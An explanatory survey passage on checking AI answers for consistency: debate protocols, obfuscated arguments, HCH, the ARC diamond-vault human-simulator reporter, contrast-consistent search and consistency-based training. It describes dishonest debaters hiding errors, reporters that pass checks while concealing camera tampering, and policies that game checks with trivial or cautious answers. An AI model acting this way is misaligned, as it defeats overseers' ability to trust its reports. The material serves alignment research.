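An opponent who knows where the error is could lead the supervisor straight to it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to take turns making short statements. A person then judges which one gave the most true and useful information. On a tree of questions, one debater gives an answer and its subanswers, and the other chooses which subanswer to dispute. They repeat this with the disputed subanswer until they reach a question the judge can answer.

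If a wrong answer follows from its subanswers, at least one of them must also be wrong, so a sufficiently capable opponent can always trace the error down the tree. If each step splits a contract in half, ten choices are enough to reach the flawed clause among 1,024, and thirty are enough for a billion.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* illustrates this with a large change to a program. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a single call to a library. The system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check which version is installed.

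Debate may be useful even when nobody could write out the whole tree. A model may reach an answer by a short route that only it can follow, while the version a person could judge is too long for the model to produce (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*). In that case, the debaters write out only the path they disagree about.

Irving and colleagues proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE with a judge who has limited time, and Chen and colleagues note that the result still holds when human judgement is a black box. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski objected that the judge has to accept claims about large computations until somebody refutes them, which makes sense only if at least one debater is honest. The judge also has to assume that an honest debater could find the error.

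### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which that assumption failed. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong but did not know which step contained the error.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, the product of two very large primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method can factor it in practice. A dishonest debater defends the claim that it has no prime factors by picking some number X and asserting that there are no factors below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one assertion is false, but would have to factor the number to keep identifying the false one as the ranges shrink.

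The honest debater can offer a proof that the fast test is reliable. But the dishonest debater can reply that some step in that proof is probably wrong, without saying which. The judge then has two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error somewhere. Every step in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the dishonest one, so a spot check will rarely find the error.

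Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that errors in the honest proof are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048. They were more worried about physics questions, such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. For all the physics questions they were studying, they thought a dishonest debater could build an argument they couldn't tell from an honest one.

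In their recipe, the debater starts with the answer it has to defend and finds a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that a false conclusion is easy to support.

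Length alone doesn't distinguish these arguments from honest ones, which can also be long. Barnes and Christiano drew two honest trees for comparison and already had around 30 questions after expanding less than half of each tree. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater at a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano considered probably unreasonable.

The experiments had already led to a new rule, cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know which branch the debate later followed. This stops the opponent from changing the meaning of an ambiguous statement to suit the branch, much as sumcheck makes the prover commit before seeing the challenge. Committing to every detail keeps the opponent from moving an error, but the honest debater still has to find it.

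Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only when picking branches at random would reveal a flaw if there were one. The argument must be either small enough for a random search to find a single error, or robust enough that only many errors could make its conclusion wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras replied in 2025 with a debate in which the honest opponent doesn't have to find the error. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

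Each round compares Bob's previous estimate for the current claim with what his new estimates for its subclaims imply. In the notation of the protocol, Alice receives a reward proportional to

s × (z − p),

where p is Bob's earlier probability for the claim, and s is 1 if she called it too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. To get z, the protocol draws a set of subanswers at random from Bob's new probabilities and applies the combination rule, which gives 1 for true or 0 for false. If Bob gave a claim 20 per cent but his estimates for its subclaims imply 60 per cent, Alice gains 0.4 on average by calling the 20 per cent too low. In the last round, z is a human judgement. Bob's reward is always the opposite of Alice's.

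Suppose Alice falsely claims that the product of two different large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can tell with a fast test that the number isn't prime, so he gives her main claim a probability of 0. He estimates that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, but he has no idea which range contains the smaller prime, so he gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is still 0.

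If Alice can't find the factor either, she can no longer profit from hiding the error. Calling one of the 90 per cent estimates too low would gain her 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose her 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero. Calling it too high also averages to zero.

But a dishonest Bob could use the same trick against a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and the main claim needs every one of them. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0 and again says that exactly one subclaim is false, giving each a 90% chance of being true. His estimates agree with each other, but he is off by 100 percentage points on the main claim and only 10 on each subclaim. If each subclaim depends on ten more, he can reduce the error to 1 point at the next level, so a person who checks a leaf may find little error.

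The protocol therefore requires an honest Alice to have a stable way of splitting the question. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each subanswer changes with probability at most ε, the combined answer changes with probability at most ρε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because Bob can overturn the conclusion by changing each subclaim with probability 0.1. In the majority vote among 99 papers, 17 errors among the 66 supporting papers would overturn the result. If Bob spreads these errors evenly, he must be wrong about each of the 66 with probability about 0.26, so ρ is about 4. The protocol also multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so catching Bob late more than makes up for what he gained earlier.

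The main theorem has two parts. If Alice can answer every question in a tree with d levels and her splits are ρ-stable, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does. On the other side, for every strategy that Alice might adopt, there is a Bob with somewhat more computing power who can hold her average reward to

P(Alice's top-level answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computation. If Alice is right on only 80 per cent of questions, for instance, Bob can limit her to 80 per cent of the honest reward plus η. She does better by answering correctly, provided that training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds well to whatever she does.

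Only the guarantee for an honest Alice depends on stability. If a true answer has no stable tree, Alice may lose while telling the truth, so the protocol can reject correct answers. Bob can still stop her from gaining from false answers.

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training will find him. The proof builds him in steps that require the correct answers, which nobody has in practice. His size can also grow in proportion to 8 to the power of q, where q is the number of subclaims in a split, because he needs a probability for every combination of answers. That factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, and it makes the bound useless for a vote among 99 papers. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the original theorem, which defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subanswer.

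### Random checks with a limit on sensitivity

The three additional authors, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol that doesn't use probability estimates. In the version that Li and colleagues published in October 2026, Alice answers every subquestion. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in her subanswers, she loses. Otherwise he picks one subanswer at random, and the debate continues there.

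Bob uses the combination rule and Alice's answers to calculate how often to pick each subanswer. If her answer is wrong and its sensitivity is at most ρ (the same quantity as in ρ-stability), he picks a wrong subanswer with probability at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, he reaches a wrong leaf with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. He can do this without knowing which claims are false, though he has to understand how the argument fits together.

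Suppose a tree has three levels of majority votes, each among 99 subclaims of which Alice says two-thirds are true, for a total of 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With ρ = 4, each random path catches a false top-level answer with probability at least 1/64, so 192 independent paths catch it about 95 per cent of the time. Each path requires one human judgement.

The guarantee holds for each question, whereas the one for prover-estimator debate holds only on average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy regardless of what the other does, which should make training easier because neither has to adapt to the other.

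Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs a number of judgements proportional to ρᵈ, so none can do much better. This result gives the lower bound for the contract. Each half has to be sound, so ρ is 2, and ten levels give 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the size of the whole tree. Spot checks save work only when ρ is smaller than the number of subquestions, so they suit conclusions that rest on many partly redundant pieces of evidence, but not proofs in which every step matters. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests requiring computer-verifiable proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

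### Experiments with a critic

No published experiment appears to have trained models with prover-estimator debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a simpler form, in which one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with known answers, and compared the judge's verdicts with and without the critic.

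The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer incorrect solutions. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the solution less often when it could rely on the critic's opinion.

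Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique produced most of the benefit. The experiment therefore supports using a capable critic, but it doesn't test whether debaters can find their way down a large tree. Elasky and colleagues also caution that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and that the result may not carry over to tasks where a program can't check the answer.

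## Which wrong answers pass the check?

If we keep only the last two digits of every answer, 10,000 combinations of a top-level answer and two subanswers pass the consistency check for the sum 17 + 25 + 8 + 30. The top-level answer is wrong in 9,900 of them. A model that picked all three answers at random would give one of these wrong combinations about 1 per cent of the time, but a model whose mistakes have a common cause can do so every time.

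### Matched errors

Suppose the numbers come from a blurred receipt and the model reads the 8 as 18. It answers 42 for 17 + 25, 48 for 8 + 30 and 90 for the whole sum. Since 42 + 48 = 90, these answers pass the check.

The model would still pass if the supervisor split the sum differently. It would answer 35 and 55 for 17 + 8 and 25 + 30, or 47 and 43 for 17 + 30 and 25 + 8, and both pairs add up to 90. If the subanswers were random guesses, each pair would add up to 90 one time in 100, and all three pairs would do so one time in a million. Because the model misread a number, all three pairs add up to 90, so the supervisor will find the mistake only by working out 8 + 30 or looking at the receipt.

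Errors like this are more likely when one model answers at both levels, because both answers come from the same weights and training data. For example, the French exclamation *Quelle déception* means "What a disappointment". A model that confuses *déception* with the English word "deception" will define it wrongly and then say that the writer sounds betrayed, which is consistent with the wrong definition. A supervisor who relied on the model for the definition would miss the mistake, though a dictionary would reveal it.

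People also make errors that are consistent with each other. In one task in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), people judge which of two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, is more likely to be the man's. The consistency rule is that the two posts can't each be more likely than the other. The human labels never broke this rule, but only 60 per cent of them were right on the test set, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Anyone who applies the same mistaken stereotype to every pair will satisfy the rule.

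Still, a model doesn't always repeat its own mistakes. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, report that in September 2023 ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, then judged the statement "7+8=15" false. They had several models judge their own answers, and GPT-4's judgements agreed with its answers 76 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. A consistency check would catch many contradictions in a model like this, but these models date from 2023, and training a model to agree with itself can remove the contradictions without correcting the mistakes behind them.

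### Circular and endless splitting

Circular splitting lets a model pass with answers supported only by each other. If two clocks agree, for example, the model can call both right or both wrong and pass either way. With thirty separate pairs of clocks, more than a billion (2³⁰) sets of answers pass, and only one of them is entirely correct.

The same problem affects HCH, an idealised human that Christiano describes in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano considered this the best way he knew to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely.

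Let H(Q, M) be the answer that Hugh gives to question Q when he can consult a machine M. Then M is a version of HCH if

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

The equation is a consistency check in which Hugh combines the subanswers. Mathematicians call a solution to this kind of equation a fixed point. If Hugh answers simple questions alone and always splits the others into simpler ones, there is only one solution. If he passes every question on unchanged, the equation becomes M(Q) = M(Q), and any set of answers satisfies it.

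A commenter on the post, cousin_it, objected that there are probably many fixed points, some of which might be weird. For example, the machine could give every question the same "universal answer", a text that brainwashes its reader into repeating it. Every copy of Hugh consults the machine, reads the text and passes it on, so the equation holds. In another fixed point, the machine might be irrationally convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof. Developers would have to approximate HCH rather than simulate endless copies of a person, and cousin_it asked whether the approximation would lead to the right fixed point.

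Christiano agreed that Hugh's behaviour doesn't determine a unique HCH if the questions aren't well-founded, meaning that some chain of subquestions never reaches one that Hugh answers alone. He replied that if there is a bad solution, developers need to work to rule it out and shouldn't count on a method finding the right one by itself.

Demski has suggested two ways to keep the tree finite. The first is to give every question a recursion budget. If Hugh receives a question with a budget of 10, any question he asks has a budget of 9, and a copy with a budget of 0 must answer without asking any questions. The answers at budget 0 determine those at budget 1, and so on, so only one set of answers is consistent. The universal answer can pass the check only if a copy of Hugh would write it without having read it.

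Demski's second remedy is to stop expanding the tree at a random point. If the whole tree has a 10 per cent chance of stopping at each level, the chance that it continues through 50 levels is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If instead each question has its own 10 per cent chance of stopping and otherwise splits in two, new branches appear faster than old ones stop, and the tree goes on for ever about 89 per cent of the time. To guarantee that it ends, each question needs at least a 50 per cent chance of stopping.

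A finite tree can still give a wrong answer if the copies at the bottom know too little. cousin_it asked what ten levels could achieve if each person had ten questions and one day of thinking. Christiano guessed that people who knew no calculus could get to general relativity, but added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it pointed out that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

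### Trivial policies

A model can pass a badly designed check with answers that don't depend on the question. A model that answers 0 to every addition question satisfies 0 + 0 = 0 at every split, however large the tree. A model that always calls the tone of a French sentence "mixed" will rarely contradict the sentence's literal meaning.

In the simplest version of the test by Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, a model answers a question and then says whether its own answer is correct. A model that always says "correct" would get a perfect score, so they had to rule out this kind of policy.

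They therefore randomised which verdict counts as consistent. For arithmetic, they ask the model at random for either a correct or an incorrect answer, then ask whether that answer is correct. The model passes when its verdict matches the request, so a model that always says "correct" now passes only half the time. For writing style, the model rewrites a sentence, for example to make it funnier, then sees the original and the rewrite in random order as options A and B and has to pick the funnier one. Always picking A also passes only half the time.

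Randomisation makes the model's verdict depend on its earlier answer, but it doesn't prevent matched errors. Suppose a model treats 7 + 8 as 16. It gives 16 when asked for a correct answer and might give 15 when asked for an incorrect one. It then calls 16 correct and 15 incorrect, so it passes the check both times.

### Models that report what people would believe

A model could also answer every question with whatever a human would believe. People's beliefs are mostly coherent, so the model's answers would be too, and they would be correct wherever people know the truth.

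*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies this policy in an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system's predictor predicts what a camera in the vault will show, and its reporter answers people's questions about what is happening. ARC wants the reporter to be a direct translator, which bases its answers on how the predictor represents the vault. Training might instead produce a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

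Suppose a robber rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond and then steals the diamond. The human simulator outputs three answers: the camera is working, the video shows the diamond, and the diamond is in the vault. The third answer follows from the other two, so it passes the check. The first answer is false, but a person who has only the video can't discover that.

ARC therefore considers checks that compare the reporter's answers across many situations. A person might find two cases with nearly the same actions and video, where tampering is obvious in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious case may be a human simulator.

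The other check looks for strange correlations. In ARC's example, a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops them. The system stops the robber 1 per cent of the time, and another 1 per cent of the time it tampers with the camera so that the diamond only appears safe. Some of the system's plans repeatedly access a particular memory location, which raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent. The predictor represents this effect, but people don't know about it.

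Under these plans, the diamond looks safe about half the time. To a person, tampering and a real rescue seem equally likely explanations, so the human simulator reports each in about 25 per cent of all cases. It reports both less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent if they were independent, because either one is enough to explain the video. A direct translator reports tampering in 49 per cent of cases and a rescue in 1 per cent, with no correlation between them. A supervisor can therefore penalise the simulator's negative correlation without knowing what the memory access does.

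ARC suspects that for any set of consistency checks, some dishonest strategy can pass. The reporter could start with the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that would look suspicious, and adjust its answers to remove them while still matching the video. It would need to identify where people's expectations are wrong, but it might not need the whole predictor to do so. If the predictor were a trillion times the size of the human's model of the world, a model only twice the size of the human's might find enough of the errors, so cheating could take less computation than honest translation.

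The report also argues more generally that if no such strategy existed, consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth, whereas people seem to need further assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, to choose between consistent stories. ARC considers this argument far from conclusive and thinks there may be a check that gives direct translation a large computational advantage.

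In *ELK prize results*, ARC considers rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator can pass these tests by using the internal state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that would fit the video, then answering questions about that situation. Its answers vary with the predictor's state but don't report what that state represents.

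Training may also favour this kind of policy because it is simpler. Evan Hubinger examines that possibility in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a post based on work with Christiano. He compares two models with the same knowledge of the world. The honest one translates a question into its internal language, finds the answer and translates it back. The other, a mimic, looks up how a human would respond to that string of characters, so it doesn't have to understand the question. If humans answered every training question correctly, both models fit the data perfectly.

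The honest model might make up the difference by reusing what its world model already contains about human language. Hubinger finds this very plausible, but gives two cases where it could fail. The world model might represent people as networks of neurons, which would make it hard to extract what their words mean. Or it might represent their language together with their mistakes, in which case the honest model would copy both.

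He then tests Christiano's proposal to reduce the complexity penalty on honest models. Training would favour simple models, but details that a consistency condition already determines wouldn't count towards a model's complexity. Christiano's condition requires the honest answer and the mimic's answer to agree, which should determine much of what the model needs to know about language. But a mimic can use a different condition, that its picture of the world must be consistent. Part of that picture then doesn't count towards its complexity, and it still repeats what humans would say.

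In a revised version, the two answers have to agree only on questions that humans can understand. A model can meet this condition by representing humans as understanding nothing, which Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains". This policy fails by itself, because the model couldn't then predict the human answers in its training data. But it meets the condition more simply than an accurate representation of humans does, so the condition no longer gives the honest model the advantage in simplicity it needs. Hubinger considers this problem basically fatal to the revised version.

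### Do strict checks leave only isolated policies?

Christiano hoped that only isolated policies would pass strict checks, and that honesty might be the easiest of these to learn. Uesato expected that coherent but often inaccurate policies would pass too. Christiano asked what such a policy would look like, since a model has to do a lot of work to stay coherent and basically needs to understand what people mean by their words. Uesato expected training for plausibility to remove some wrong answers and make the rest harder to spot.

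The number of wrong policies that pass depends on whether the checks connect different questions. Suppose questions about French fall into ten groups, and in each group the model can either answer honestly or tell one coherent but false story. If no check compares answers from different groups, all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies pass. One is honest throughout, ten are false in one group, 45 are false in two, and so on, much as Uesato described.

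If a false story in any group contradicts the truth in every other group, only two policies pass, one honest throughout and one false throughout. They are isolated because changing the answers in a single group would fail a check. One trusted answer is enough to tell them apart. But a human simulator agrees with every answer that people can check, so trusted answers don't rule it out. Christiano's hope then depends on honesty being easier to learn than human simulation.

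Another commenter on Christiano's post suggested a hypothetical result for his experiment, in which a model trained for coherence might give coherent but wrong answers 17 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a model trained on correct answers. Christiano said he would tentatively call that a negative result. He would also want to know whether the gap closed as the checks became stricter and the models improved, or whether accuracy levelled off.

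### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) tested a related idea on the internal activations of language models. It introduced contrast-consistent search, which looks for a feature that behaves consistently when a statement is negated. Burns and colleagues argued that truth has consistency properties that few other features of a language model are likely to share.

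The method takes a question such as "Is Paris in France?" and adds "Yes" to one copy and "No" to another. It records the model's activations for each copy, then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" copies or all the "No" copies, so that the added word itself matters less. A simple function called a probe converts the results into p₊, the probability that "Yes" is correct, and p₋, the probability that "No" is correct. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

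(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is a consistency check, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term rewards confidence and rules out always answering 0.5. For example, the two terms add up to 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, but 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5. Swapping every "Yes" and "No" leaves this total unchanged, so the method can't distinguish the truth from its opposite without outside information.

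Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the same condition. For example, a probe could give p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if a question contains the letter z, and the reverse if it doesn't, for a total of zero. The condition never compares one question with another, so all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of yes-or-no answers to 100 questions satisfy it.

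A simple probe can't represent every one of these sets, so the result depends on which features are easiest to find in the activations. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the probe often detected a prominent feature unrelated to the model's knowledge, such as whether a statement agreed with a character in the prompt. They expect future methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. ARC found the same difficulty with the human simulator.

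Their proof concerns a very weak check, whereas Christiano hoped for many checks that connect different answers. Internal coherence maximization, the method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, does compare answers to different questions. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. To show its limits, the researchers stipulated that any poem containing the word "sun" was better than one that didn't. The method did no better than random guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun and coherence between labels gives it no information about what the researchers prefer.

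The same thing can happen when researchers want the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested contrast-consistent search and other methods on political statements. Each statement was labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the prompt specified which one to predict. Most methods predicted political leaning even when the prompt specified correctness.

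They also gave a model two solutions to a school maths problem, one correct and one incorrect. They picked one of the two at random and added extra punctuation, changed its tense or had a character in the prompt agree with it. None of these changes affects which solution is correct, but performance fell, most of all with the most prominent ones.

Some of their tests resemble Christiano's plan to combine known answers with coherence conditions. These tests used correct labels from an easy task to exclude irrelevant features, and applied an unsupervised method to the hard task. This sometimes worked better than the other methods, but not reliably. Combining several probes, in the hope that at least one would track the truth, was also unreliable.

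These results support Uesato's view that coherent but inaccurate policies remain, at least under the checks that researchers have tried. However, Canavan and colleagues used models with only 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning step by step. The consistency condition in contrast-consistent search also compares only two answers to one question. Christiano was thinking of answers that still look coherent however a person investigates them, which is much harder for a dishonest policy to achieve.

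## How is the check used in training?

A failed check doesn't show which answer is wrong, so a developer who trains on it has to decide what should change. The developer can compute a new target for the top-level answer, add a disagreement penalty to the training loss, reward answers that agree with their subanswers, or select or repair sets of answers before training on them.

### A computed target

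Amplification computes a target for the top-level answer from the subanswers. It needs a collection of questions and a person, H, who can split them. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, four processes run at the same time:

1. H takes a question Q, asks a subquestion, and gets a subanswer from the current model, X. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer. The system records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
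2. A second model, H′, learns from these records to imitate H. It predicts which subquestions H would ask and what final answer H would give.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help. The system records each question with its final answer, A*.
4. X learns to give A* when it sees only Q. Its objective is to maximise the average of log p(A* | Q), the log probability it assigns to the target.

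H′ saves the person's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine subanswers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions directly. H′ has to be trained throughout X's training, because X's subanswers change as X improves.

X starts by answering at random, so it is no use to H at first. One experimental task shows how X improves from there. A permutation moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item ends up after up to 63 moves. To find an item's position after 12 moves, H asks X where it is after six, then where an item starting from there would be after six more. H can answer questions about two or three moves without X. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can use X to answer questions about four to seven moves, then eight to fifteen, and so on. Errors on questions about fewer moves also carry over to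 questions about more moves, because H builds each target from X's subanswers.

Outside knowledge comes from how H chooses subquestions and combines their answers, and from the answers to leaf questions. In the experiments, H received the correct answers to leaf questions, such as where one move takes an item, directly rather than from X.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five small computing tasks. A program served as H, and the table shows how many times the system called it.

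| Task | What X had to find | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | An item's position after repeated moves | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | The value of a variable in a list of 64 definitions | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which of several separate trees contains a given point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs matching a pattern | 10,000 |

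Experiments on five tasks compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trained the same kind of model on correct answers. Amplification solved all five with at most a modest increase in training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed none for questions that were broken down into subquestions.

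In the shortest-path task, H also checked X's subanswers. To find the distance from x to y, H asked X for the first point on the route and tested whether that point was next to x. If it wasn't, H returned a question mark instead of a distance. To improve the routes, H compared two suggestions for the first point and kept the one that X estimated was closer to the destination.

Using a program that splits questions perfectly doesn't test whether people could split real ones. Christiano and colleagues sketch how a person might compare two designs for a transit system by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, but weighing these against each other requires value judgements that no fixed rule supplies. The training questions must also be broad enough to include the subquestions, since X would otherwise not be trained on them.

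Amplification discards the splits after training, and X may learn a quite different way to solve the task. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also uses splits to build training labels for a model that then answers each problem in one pass. It compares this with splitting each test question without that training. On one task, which concerns the longest run in a string, the initial model scored 98 to 100 per cent on the short lengths it started from, but 54.2 per cent on lengths of 11 to 83. Cutting a long string into blocks of at most ten characters brings each subquestion back within the model's range, but the model must then answer every block each time.

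### A penalty for disagreement

A developer who already has some correct answers can keep the usual training loss and add a term for disagreement:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × disagreement.

The ordinary loss measures how far the model's answers are from the labels, and λ sets how heavily contradictions are penalized. Tascon-Morales et al. (2022), in *Consistency-preserving Visual Question Answering in Medical Imaging*, used this combined loss for questions about medical images. They linked main questions, which require reasoning, to subquestions about what the image shows. Each training batch included linked pairs, and only those pairs contributed to the disagreement term.

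*Logical Implications for Visual Question Answering Consistency* (2023) applies the penalty to pairs in which one answer implies another. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance that a dog is asleep on the sofa, but only a 30 per cent chance that the picture contains a dog. If it answers the two questions independently, it contradicts itself 0.9 × 0.7 = 63 per cent of the time. Raising the second probability to 90 per cent would cut this to 9 per cent, and lowering the first to 10 per cent would cut it to 7 per cent. The penalty alone does not favour the change that matches the picture, so that preference has to come from the labels in the ordinary loss.

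Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize for Self-Consistency*, put many such methods into one framework. They define a function φ that scores a group of questions and answers together. For a question and its subquestions, φ can be 0 when the top-level answer passes the check and −1 when it fails, so the average of φ is minus the probability of failing. Let θ stand for the model's weights, p for the distribution of answers it gives, and L(θ) for the ordinary objective, written so that higher is better. The check can then enter training in three forms:

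- **Hard constraint:** maximise L(θ) subject to E[φ] = 0.
- **Soft constraint:** maximise L(θ) + λE[φ].
- **Posterior regularisation:** maximise L(θ) − min KL(q ‖ p), where the minimum is over all distributions q that satisfy the check.

The hard constraint allows no failures, while the soft one trades them against the ordinary objective, L. Suppose a change to the model would lower its failure rate from 10 to 4 per cent but also lower L by 0.03. The change is worth making if λ = 1, because the drop in failures then adds 0.06, but not if λ = 0.3, because it then adds only 0.018, which is less than the loss in L.

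KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Posterior regularisation finds the consistent distribution closest to the model's current one, then moves the model towards it. The paper has a plus sign before the KL term, but the procedure it describes needs a minus, because a plus would reward the model for moving away from the consistent distribution.

A check on sampled text usually returns only pass or fail, which provides no gradient for ordinary training, so these forms need different procedures. Pres and colleagues suggest enforcing a hard constraint when the model is in use, by discarding answers that fail, and optimising a soft constraint with reinforcement learning. Posterior regularisation is usually done by fine-tuning on samples that pass.

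Outside knowledge enters through L and φ. A program can evaluate φ for a sum, but for French tone the developer would need a person or another language model to judge whether the answers fit together. Pres and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy φ with answers so cautious that they never contradict anything. They recommend also rewarding helpful and specific answers during training, or limiting how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour.

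### A reward for agreement

In reinforcement learning, a developer samples answers, scores them, and makes high-scoring answers more likely. To use the check as the score, the developer samples several top-level answers to Q, samples the subanswers separately, and gives each top-level answer a reward of 1 if it follows from the subanswers and 0 if it doesn't. The objective is the average reward, which is the probability of passing the check.

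For instance, a model might answer 17 + 25 + 8 + 30 eight times, giving 80 in five samples, 60 in two and 90 in one. The problem is split into 17 + 25 and 8 + 30. If the model's subanswers are 42 and 38, the five samples of 80 earn the reward, and training makes 80 more likely. If it misreads the 8 as 18 and gives 42 and 48, only the sample of 90 earns the reward. The outside knowledge in this signal comes from the way the problem is split, the rule that the subanswers are added, and any subanswers that someone checks.

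The subanswers have to come from separate samples so that the model can't add 42 and 48 to get its total, or settle on 90 and then choose subanswers that fit. Separate samples can still contain errors that agree with each other, for example if the model misreads the receipt the same way each time.

Separate sampling also makes the reward noisier. If the model correctly answers 42 to one subquestion in 90 per cent of samples and 38 to the other in 80 per cent, independently, both subanswers are right only 72 per cent of the time, so a correct total sometimes goes unrewarded. The developer can sample the subanswers several times and average the results, but this takes more computation.

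*CLARity* (2025) checks whether the reasoning and final answer in a single response agree. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, a smaller language model reads the reasoning and identifies which options it supports. The model being trained is penalized if those options don't match its final answer, or if its reasoning contains no clear judgements. This check catches a response that argues for B and then answers C, but it misses a bad argument for C followed by the answer C.

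Many rewards that use subquestions depend on known answers instead of on whether the model's answers agree with each other. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses known answers for both the subquestions and the main question. On problems that the model usually fails, half the reward depends on how many subanswers are correct before the first mistake, and the other half requires every subanswer and the final answer to be correct. With four subquestions, a model that gets only the third one wrong earns 0.5 × 2/4 = 0.25, even if its final answer is right. The model therefore gets no credit for guessing later answers without solving the earlier steps.

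In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), only the answer to the original problem is known, and the model earns a reward only for getting that answer right. The rationale is that correct solutions to the subproblems make a correct final answer more likely, so the known answer provides indirect evidence about the subanswers. In amplification, by contrast, correct leaf answers support the answers above them.

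A developer who has labels for both final answers and subanswers must decide how much the subanswers should count. *Composition-Grounded Data Synthesis for Visual Reasoning* (2025) compares adding λ times the subquestion accuracy to the final-answer reward with taking whichever of the two is larger. With λ = 0.5, a model that gets every subquestion right but only 60 per cent of final answers averages 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 under the sum. A model that gets 20 per cent of subquestions and 80 per cent of final answers right averages only 0.9, despite its better final answers. Under the maximum, subquestions count only when the final answer is wrong. If the second model's subquestion accuracy is the same whether or not its final answer is right, the averages become 0.8 and 0.82, so the second model scores higher.

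### Selecting consistent examples

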